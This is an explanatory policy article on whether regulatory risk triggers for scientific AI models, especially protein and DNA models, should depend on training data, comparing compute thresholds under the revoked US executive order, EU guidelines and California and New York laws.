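# Should risk triggers for scientific AI models depend on the data they are trained on?

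## What a risk trigger is and what scientific AI models learn from

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the United States government on any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", meaning mostly the letter codes of proteins, DNA or RNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training runs, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order has since been rescinded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It is still an open question whether biological models should have a lower threshold than other models and, if so, whether models of molecules, materials or weather should have their own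 thresholds too.

### What a trigger does

Each of those numbers is a risk trigger, a measurable condition that subjects a model to a duty such as reporting, testing or restricted release. A trigger selects models for closer attention but does not measure harm, and a model just above the line may be no more dangerous than one just below it. Other areas of law use triggers too. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Reaching that number does not itself make a platform harmful, but users are easy to count, and regulators can use the count to find the companies most worth examining.

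A trigger can miss a dangerous model. No one is then required to test it, and the mistake may be permanent if the developer has released open weights, which means publishing the model's learned parameters so that anyone can run and change it. A trigger can also catch a harmless model, in which case the developer pays for tests and paperwork that protect no one, and officials spend time on reports they did not need. Lowering the threshold makes misses rarer but needless burdens more common, so no threshold avoids both.

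Heim and Koessler examined this trade-off for general-purpose models, which do many unrelated tasks and are usually built on language. They estimated that, as of 2024, a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would focus on the few models beyond the existing frontier, at some risk of missing a dangerous one. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would leave a wide margin of safety but capture the most models that later proved harmless. The trade-off is harder for specialised biological tools, which Heim and Koessler estimated need roughly a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to include these tools therefore covers a large number of developers, many with far less money for compliance than a leading AI company.

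### Compute, capability and data triggers

A compute trigger depends on the number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step. The count is a total over the whole training run, not a measure of a chip's speed. One Nvidia A100, a processor that many developers used for training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed.

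Compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this ease of early identification, however imperfect, as the main reason lawmakers rely on compute. But compute is only indirectly related to harm. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting its data), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They also doubt that the relationships hold equally well in every field of science, and they were unsure whether a compute trigger made sense for biology in particular.

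A capability trigger depends on what a model has been shown, or judged, able to do or help someone do. Often the measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) rate capability as a better guide to risk than compute. They would use compute as a first filter and capability to determine which safeguards a developer must add. But capability is hard to test. Testers cannot run a model that does not exist yet, small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result, and a model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks the ability. A developer may also choose tests on which its model does badly.

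Setting a limit on risk itself, as aviation does, would be more direct. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues like the principle but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions, so for now they would use such limits to help choose capability triggers.

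A data trigger depends on what data a model was trained on. The biological clause of the 2023 order applied only to models that met both a data condition and a compute condition. Developers know what data they are about to train on, so a data condition can apply as early as a compute condition. Whether it selects the right models depends on how closely the kind of data corresponds to the kind of danger, and most of the disagreement is about this.

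### Five kinds of scientific model

A data modality is a kind of data a model learns from, such as text, protein sequences, DNA, molecular structures or weather records. A scientific foundation model is a large model, trained on broad scientific data, that users can adapt to many tasks in its field. Biological models are scientific foundation models trained mainly on protein, DNA, RNA or related data.

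**Protein models** take in chains of amino acids. There are 20 common amino acids, each with its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. During training, the developer hides some of the letters and the model learns to fill them in. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained one such model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. ESMC outputs a probability for each amino acid at each hidden position and a numerical summary of the whole protein. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes a companion model, ESMFold2, which uses those summaries to predict the position of every atom in the folded protein from its amino-acid sequence. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of the compact designs attached as intended, depending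 on the target. Biohub assessed the risks and then released the weights of both models openly.

**Genomic models** read DNA sequences, which use only four letters but can be very long. The best-known is Evo 2. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, its developers trained it on roughly nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, and it can write new sequences about a million letters long. Biologists use such models to predict whether a mutation will matter and to draft new genes. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to generate whole genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of these worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that the longer sequences Evo 2 writes often lack the large-scale organisation of natural genomes.

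**Chemistry models** take in molecules, either as strings of symbols for the atoms and bonds or as atoms positioned in space. Chemical language models, which read the strings, predict properties such as solubility or toxicity, and some propose new molecules. UMA, which Meta released in 2025, instead takes in the elements and positions of a group of atoms. It predicts the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom, which chemists need to simulate a reaction. Meta trained it on crystals and catalysts as well as molecules, so chemistry and materials models already overlap.

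**Materials models** mostly deal with crystals, whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. With Microsoft's MatterGen (2025), the user specifies a property, such as a certain magnetic strength or stiffness, and the model generates a candidate crystal, including its elements, their positions and the repeating cell. Such models can be used to search for better batteries and magnets.

**Weather models** learn from decades of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity records on a global grid. Aurora, another Microsoft model from 2025, uses the recent state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Forecasters extend the forecast by feeding each output back in as input. With further training, Aurora can also forecast air pollution and ocean waves.

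Unlike all five, a language model gives the user advice and explanation in ordinary words. Chan and colleagues list its scientific uses as finding and combining information, helping to plan experiments, writing code and troubleshooting. A person can begin with a vague question and ask for clarification, which a protein model does not allow. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *xTrimoPGLM* that a language model can take on a new task from a text description alone, while protein models cannot. Users of protein models usually have to train another component to turn the model's numerical summaries into the property they care about.

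So a language model could bring a novice closer to what a trained biologist knows, while a protein or DNA model mainly extends what a trained biologist can design. Somebody still has to make the designed molecule. For many biological designs that means ordering DNA, and makers of DNA and RNA can then check what the customer orders and who the customer is, which is called synthesis screening.

### Counting the compute of a protein model

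For models that read their data as a sequence of tokens, the standard estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. A token is the unit the model reads, usually part of a word in a language model and a single amino acid in a protein model. The factor of six comes from the two halves of each training step. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, which gives two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. *C3P* (2026), a study of bacterial gene regulation, shows both counts side by side: six per parameter and token for training a model, and two for merely running one.

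The formula does not depend on what the tokens represent. *C3P* applies it to DNA, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to molecules. But the formula assumes that every parameter acts once on every token, so a model with a different design needs its own count.

Take xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap Research and Tsinghua University. It has 100 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens:

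6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The trillion is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The training set held about 200 billion amino acids, and the model went over them about five times on average.

The result is six times the American threshold for biological models, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* also found. It is about 17 times below 10^25, the threshold above which European law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and about 170 times below the general American threshold of 10^26. A language model with the same number of parameters and tokens would have been far below any threshold for reporting. According to Epoch AI, training xTrimoPGLM-100B took about as much compute as training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released three years earlier.

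Here are four protein models against the 10^23 line:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | Published estimate | Position against 10^23 (by 6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPLM-Flash | 652 million | 726 billion | 2.8 × 10^21 | none | about 35 times below |
| ESM-2 650M | 652 million | 1 trillion | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 | about 26 times below |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.37 × 10^23 | about 2 times above |
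| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above |

For ESMC 6B, applying the rule to the token count in EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* gives a result within about 6% of the compute figure on the model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*. For ESM-2 650M, the published figure is four times the rule's estimate. Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026) explain in the *HyPLM Technical Report* that the published figure was calculated from days of processor time rather than from a count of parameters and tokens.

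The difference is larger when one model is built from another. DPLM-650M is a continuation of ESM-2 650M, and its final stage of training took 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Including the parent model's training brings the total to 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, eleven times as much. The counting method doesn't matter for models far from the threshold, but Epoch AI counted more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of 10^23 FLOP, and for some of those it could determine whether a duty applied. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists.

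### What kind of data, and which data

The word "biological" in a data trigger specifies the data's modality but not its content, meaning which proteins or genomes the model learned from. According to Epoch AI, 97% of the proteins in UniProtKB, one of the main public collections of protein sequences, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants, fungi and bacteria, and 2% come from viruses. Only some of those viruses are known to cause disease. A model trained on the whole collection would have the same modality as one trained only on the cellular proteins.

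Developers already change the content of training data without changing its modality. Chan and colleagues report that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. This is an example of pretraining data filtering, which means excluding chosen data from training so that a model does not learn what it contains. Biohub varied the content of ESMC's training data for ordinary scientific reasons. Metagenomic data, which come from sequencing all the organisms in a sample, such as soil or seawater, together, made up 64% of the first stage and 37.5% of the last. Content can also matter after training. On its own website, Biohub restricts the use of sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins but lets users work with other proteins.

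Models can also learn about the same subject from different types of data. A virus's genome is a DNA or RNA sequence, while a research article about that virus is text. A trigger that refers only to sequence data does not cover the article.

When a training set mixes biological data with other data, the biological clause applies only if the data are "primarily" biological. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 FLOP in training, and its data included protein and gene databases. Most of the data were text, however, so Epoch AI judged that the model probably fell outside the clause. The roughly 7 billion public protein sequences average 200 amino acids each, which comes to about 1.4 trillion tokens. Large language models at the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could have added all of these sequences to such a training set without making it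 "primarily" biological.

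## How laws and official guidance have treated data type

Among the main American and European rules for AI models, only Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute trigger for models trained on one kind of scientific data, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union also considers modality, but its approach leaves most scientific models outside its rules for general-purpose models. California and New York use a single compute threshold regardless of training data.

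### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department

Both thresholds in the 2023 order, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for biological models, were interim figures. According to the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce was to define which models were subject to reporting requirements, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly.

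A company above either threshold had to file the same reports. Until official testing guidance existed, these had to include the results of any tests the company had run on whether its model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. The order therefore applied this duty to developers of both large language models and biological models, but set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

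A neighbouring clause, on foreign customers who rent American computing power, set a single threshold of 10^26 and added a condition on the computing cluster. It was aimed at cyberattacks, for which a protein model has no obvious use. The reporting clause set no separate threshold for chemistry, materials or weather models, so their developers would have had to report only above 10^26. The word "sequence" narrowed the clause further, because a model trained mostly on microscope images of cells, for example, would not obviously have met that description.

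The order aimed the reporting duty at developers of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has enough parameters to meet the size requirement, but ESMC 6B does not, although its training compute was above the biological threshold. The interim clause covered "any model" above its thresholds, so it is unclear whether the developer of a model like ESMC 6B would have had to report.

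The order also commissioned research on the same question. It directed the Secretary of Defense to arrange a National Academies study of the risks from generative models trained on biological data, including the security implications of training them on pathogen datasets that the government held or funded. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and to recommend how to regulate their training and release. The order set the 10^23 figure before these studies could support or change it.

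In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring regular reports on large AI training runs (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone in the United States who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have to notify the bureau each quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The draft rule set no condition on the type of training data. In the accompanying notes, the bureau wrote that models trained primarily on biological sequences, which had a threshold of 10^23 operations, would "be addressed in a separate survey". It gave no date for that survey and did not explain why it had separated these models from the others.

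The burden on small developers is a plausible reason, though the bureau did not give it. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, all well-resourced technology companies. On that basis, the department certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses and organisations. It would have had more trouble certifying this with a threshold of 10^23 operations. About 530 Nvidia A100 processors running at their full rated speed can perform that many operations in a week, while 10^26 would take about 530,000. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed and would need more processors. A research group can rent several hundred processors, but very few organisations can obtain hundreds of thousands. The bureau's definition of a "company" could also include academic institutions and research centres.

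President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. The revocation removed both the interim figures and the instruction behind the Commerce proposal. The order was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which contains no argument about AI, compute thresholds or biological models, so the revocation is poor evidence on whether the biological threshold was a good idea.

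### The 2024 request on chemical and biological models

While the Commerce proposal was open for comment, another part of the department published a request for information on a wider group of models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the government's AI Safety Institute, called them "chem-bio AI models". NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) applied the term to any model that helps someone analyse, predict or design new sequences, structures or functions in chemistry or biology.

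Unlike the executive order's definition, this one includes chemistry, covers structures and functions as well as sequences, and sets no compute threshold. Most importantly, it depends on what a model can help someone do, so a model could qualify regardless of its training data. NIST's examples included foundation models trained on chemical or biological data, protein design tools, genome assembly tools and automated laboratories. NIST did not mention materials or weather models.

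Read literally, the definition would also include a language model that can help analyse a new protein. NIST does not seem to have intended this. In a later question, it asked about the risks when a large language model uses a "specialized chem-bio AI model or tool", which suggests it saw the two as separate things that might be combined.

NIST imposed no duties, and most of its questions concerned how to test such models and limit their misuse. It asked how far one evaluation method could apply across different types of chem-bio model, and how far each type needed its own. If protein, genome and chemistry models each need different tests, a single capability trigger for the whole group would be hard to apply. NIST also asked which datasets posed the greatest risk if someone used them to train a released model further, which concerns the content of data as well as its modality. The comment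 period closed on 3 December 2024, seven weeks before the revocation.

### The European Union's test

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier duties on providers of those "with systemic risk". These duties cover a scientific model only if it counts as general-purpose. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but a developer cannot easily check a model against this definition.

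The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. The Commission will normally consider a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The European compute threshold is the same as the one in the American biological clause, 10^23 operations, but its effect is nearly the reverse. In the United States, developers had to report a model above the threshold if its training data were primarily biological. In Europe, a model above the threshold is normally in scope if it produces language or images, but normally not if it produces only protein sequences. The European condition also concerns a model's output, whereas the American one concerned its training data.

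The Commission says it singles out language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and because no other modality gives them such a wide range of capabilities. This reasoning is about breadth rather than danger, so the criterion would not cover a model that is hazardous only within one narrow field.

The Commission changed its compute figure after a public consultation. Its draft had included several example models below 10^23 FLOP, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission decided that such models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Many scientific models come from similar developers.

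One of the Commission's examples of an out-of-scope model is "trained specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems" using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute in the criterion. If the model cannot generate text, speech, or images or video from text, the criterion still indicates that it is not general-purpose, and the result is confirmed if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission applies the same reasoning to a model that plays chess. "Physical systems" might cover models such as UMA, which predicts the forces on atoms, but none of the examples mentions molecules, proteins or DNA.

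The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, would fall outside it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power also extends only to general-purpose models.

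The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it meets the compute part of the European criterion. It outputs strings of letters that represent amino acids. The Commission counts computer code as text but does not discuss protein or DNA sequences. Its reasons for choosing language do not fit these sequences well, because people cannot use them to converse. The model would therefore probably fall outside the criterion, however much compute was used to train it.

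A lawyer could still argue that xTrimoPGLM-100B counts as general because predicting the structure, function and stability of proteins amounts to a wide range of tasks. The Commission allows for exceptional models that fail the criterion but still show significant generality. The model also fits a broad test suggested by one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. Under that test, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. The Commission's treatment of weather models suggests that it would regard the protein tasks as belonging to one field, and therefore as a narrow range. However, the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

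Even if the argument succeeded, a protein model below 10^25 FLOP would ordinarily face only the basic duties, which don't include testing for biological misuse. The provider would have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It could avoid most of the documentation if it released the weights under a free and open-source licence and didn't charge for the model.

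The kind of data can still matter for a language model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider may try to rebut the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission advises providers who try this to describe how they selected and processed their data. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models in general. A provider that removed virology papers from the training data of an otherwise leading model would probably not succeed, because the model would still match other leading models at most other tasks. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

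Further training on biological data does not by itself create new duties either. Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a language model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, which is more than was used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B. A laboratory could therefore continue training such a language model on a very large set of protein sequences without taking on a provider's duties.

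### California and New York

California enacted the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

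Both laws apply to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither sets a lower threshold for biological models. xTrimoPGLM-100B is far below the threshold, and it might not qualify as a foundation model anyway. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A protein model is adaptable within biology, but its output is hard to describe as general.

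Both laws include biological weapons in their definition of catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, among other ways. But the laws require developers to address biological harm only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

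Under the New York law, a developer must add the compute it uses for fine-tuning and other modifications to the compute used to train the original model. A frontier language model trained further on DNA sequences would therefore remain above the law's compute threshold, while a small protein model given the same further training would still be far below it.

Revenue affects how much a frontier developer must do. But every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum. The report gives, among other things, the model's release date, intended uses and output modalities. This disclosure is not a trigger, because no further duty depends on which modalities the developer lists.

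A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments and send state officials regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models. California's legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. They raised it, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, in response to opponents' concerns.

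New York's earlier bill used spending on compute instead. The version published by the New York State Senate applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million training one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The final law adopted California's revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties.

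Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance, but it has little to do with what a model can do. If a state added a lower threshold for biological models and kept the revenue test, many biotechnology start-ups and non-profit institutes would only have to file the basic report and report any serious incidents. Large pharmaceutical companies would have to do much more, even for a model with the same abilities.

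**Universities.** New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Gluck notes that California has no such exemption. Its revenue test would not necessarily protect a university, since many large ones take in more than $500 million a year.

The exemption for academic research has little practical effect on biology at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because the biological models described so far are far below it. Universities build many biological models, and Tsinghua University helped to build xTrimoPGLM-100B. If New York set a lower threshold for these models, the exemption would therefore leave out a large share of the developers that the threshold was meant to reach. The exemption would not cover a university outside New York, even if its researchers made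 the same kind of model available in the state.

Both states have ways to revisit their definitions. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports from 2028, which must include any changes it recommends to the law. Either body could propose a separate biological figure, but its state's legislature would have to adopt it.

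The difference between these rules is easiest to see with three models of similar size:

| Rule | Protein model, 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Weather model, 10^24 FLOP | Language model, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Report to the government | No report | No report |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Left to a separate survey | No report | No report |
| EU guidelines | Probably outside | Outside | Basic duties for general-purpose models |
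| California, SB 53 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | No duty | No duty | No duty |

### Federal policy at the end of 2026

Congress has not set a trigger to replace the one in the revoked order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, reports that no federal law gives the government broad powers to regulate AI, either in general or in biology. The federal biosecurity programme with enforceable legal penalties covers certain pathogens and toxins, not the models that might be used to design them.

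The White House has instead focused on laboratory work and DNA orders. Its July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous biological agent that they first designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that could design new agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. Outside that exception, a developer could train a biological model of any size without falling under the prohibition, but a laboratory that tried to make one of the model's designs might be stopped.

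A second policy, from 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers that screen both the customer and the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that these responsibilities fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools.

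The bills that the Congressional Research Service describes would not restore a data-based trigger either. S. 4069 would have NIST develop definitions, standards and resources to make biological datasets ready for AI models. The bill would help supply developers with biological data, whereas the 2023 order made the use of such data a reason to ask them for reports. S. 3952 would have NIST establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against its unintended use in developing chemical, biological and radiological threats. This is closer to a capability approach, since evaluation tools could later support a trigger based on what a model can do. S. 4363 would have the next national biodefence assessment examine the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant laws.

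All three bills belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

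## The case for stricter triggers on biological models

Much of the argument for stricter triggers on biological models comes from specialists in biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or accidental outbreaks), especially those at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They accept that the models they have examined probably add little to the danger of a pandemic. But they worry about later models, which a general compute trigger would miss and no government could withdraw once a developer had published the weights.

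### Low compute

The largest training runs for specialised biological models use about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what the leading language models use, according to Epoch AI's 2026 survey of 1,196 models in biology. The smallest runs with a compute estimate used about 10^17 FLOP. Among protein models, the top language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones, such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties of a protein. A single trigger at 10^26 FLOP therefore covers no specialised biological model, and a government that wants reports on any of them needs a lower threshold or another kind of trigger.

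Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, went further, telling the industry and technology committee of Canada's House of Commons that a system trained on biological sequences needs less compute to learn how to make a biological weapon, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Harris cited the lower American threshold in support, which shows that officials in Washington had made a similar judgement, but not that they were right. Harris also advised against writing any compute figure into statute, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute and regulators can change a number faster than a parliament can.

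### Designs instead of advice

A chatbot that explains a known pathogen passes on what some experts already know, while a design model might propose something no expert has seen. This contrast is central to *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comments on NIST's request for information about chemical and biological models. The Center thinks uplift trials are unsuitable for a biological model on its own, because they measure access to existing knowledge and because it is unclear what the comparison group would be. In trials of language models, that group usually has only the internet. A capability trigger based only on uplift for novices could therefore miss a dangerous design model.

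*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) draws a related distinction between the number of people able to cause harm and the worst harm anyone could cause.

Language models mainly increase the number of people who could make biological weapons. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make them, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. An assistant that corrected the cult's misunderstandings and helped with failed experiments might have helped it succeed.

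Biological design tools mainly increase the worst harm that a skilled group could do. Some biologists think that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and Sandbrink feared that design tools might help someone make a pathogen that does both. Such tools might also make governments more willing to use biological weapons. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops, and more predictable weapons would weaken that reason for restraint.

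The two effects can combine. If a language model can operate a design tool for its user, more people can reach the higher ceiling. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative and expected the two kinds of system to converge.

Experts still use the distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists, some of whom emphasised wider access and others the higher ceiling. Their suggestions included more rigorous oversight of higher-risk design tools. But their broad agreement is informed opinion rather than measurement, because several cautioned that laboratory skill, variable experiments and poor data make it hard to say how much AI helps in practice.

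### Release and spread

Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, is the usual example of the trouble with open weights. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from the training data and then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data about viruses that infect humans. In *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues point out that this virus family was harmless, but they take the episode as proof that a developer's precautions may not last. Three of them also co-authored the Evo paper.

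The share of developers who release weights is less clear. The Center's preliminary analysis found that most biological models had open weights, while Epoch AI's survey found open weights for about 23% of models and open code for running the model for 58%. Even the 23% figure means that about 275 models have weights that can't be withdrawn.

Few developers of biological models check for misuse voluntarily. In the same survey, 95% of frontier language models had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Only about 30 of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment, and about 18 of those were frontier language models. A law requiring developers to assess models before release would therefore change more for biological developers than for leading language-model companies, which mostly do this already. Many of the unassessed models may not need an assessment, since the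 survey includes narrow tools with no obvious connection to weapons.

The argument's last step is that a contagious pathogen, unlike a toxic chemical, can spread far beyond the place where someone released it. Sandbrink gives this as a reason why biological risks may exceed chemical ones. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue for the same reason that evaluators should look first for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. If an open model helped someone start a pandemic, a regulator could not recall the model or the pathogen the way it can recall most products after the first injuries.

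### What supporters have proposed

Supporters agree that someone should check the riskiest models before release, but they have not settled on a compute figure.

Bloomfield and colleagues wanted national governments to legislate. In the United States, a federal agency would have an independent body evaluate certain advanced models before release and could then impose safety measures, with a presumption in favour of openness. The rules would apply to private companies and government-funded researchers. A model would qualify if its developer had used very large amounts of compute (the article's example is 10^26 operations, not 10^23) on very large amounts of biological data. A model trained with less compute would also qualify if its training data were especially sensitive and not widely available, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their ability to spread.

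At 10^26, the compute condition would have caught only very large general models that had also been trained on a great deal of biological data. Only the condition about sensitive data could have caught a specialised model. In practice, the article proposed separate evaluation and a data trigger, with no lower compute trigger for biology. Its authors deliberately kept the class narrow because they thought that trying to control a vast range of AI research would do more harm than good.

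The Center did ask for the lower figure in its December 2024 comments. It wanted closer scrutiny of a biological model if the developer claimed a capability of concern, the training data were highly sensitive, or the training compute exceeded the executive order's 10^23. This could mean reviewing the model's documentation and likely abilities, or testing it before release. The Center justified the compute condition by saying that models with the most compute are generally the most capable, and it described 10^23 as the frontier at the time. That is a reason to examine the largest biological models, but it does not show that danger begins at 10^23.

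The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's other comments to the government concentrate on evaluation. Its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (March 2024) made the same recommendations for leading language models and broad biological tools. In April, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues wrote to a congressional commission on biotechnology on behalf of the Center and three other organisations. Their *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (2024) called for mandatory tests of "highly capable" models for pandemic risk before deployment.

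After President Trump revoked the executive order, *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* made four main recommendations on behalf of the Center, none of which was a compute trigger. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) asked in it that the AI Safety Institute or a successor develop tests for the most worrying capabilities and determine which models needed which tests. By October 2025, the Center's two main requests were an updated framework for synthesis screening and a certification programme at NIST (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Black, Webster and colleagues (2026), who include two Center researchers, have since focused on training data, which they describe as closely tied to what a model can do.

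### Which steps support a separate trigger

Biological models are trained with so little compute that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss a dangerous one. But low compute is not evidence that any of them are dangerous. Weather models also fall below the threshold, and that is not a reason to test them for misuse.

A lower compute threshold would not necessarily find the right models either. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead expects compute to be a less reliable guide to risk for biological tools than for language models, partly because the tools differ so much from one another. The Center itself warned in December 2024 that the most harmful biological models might be small ones with particularly worrying abilities.

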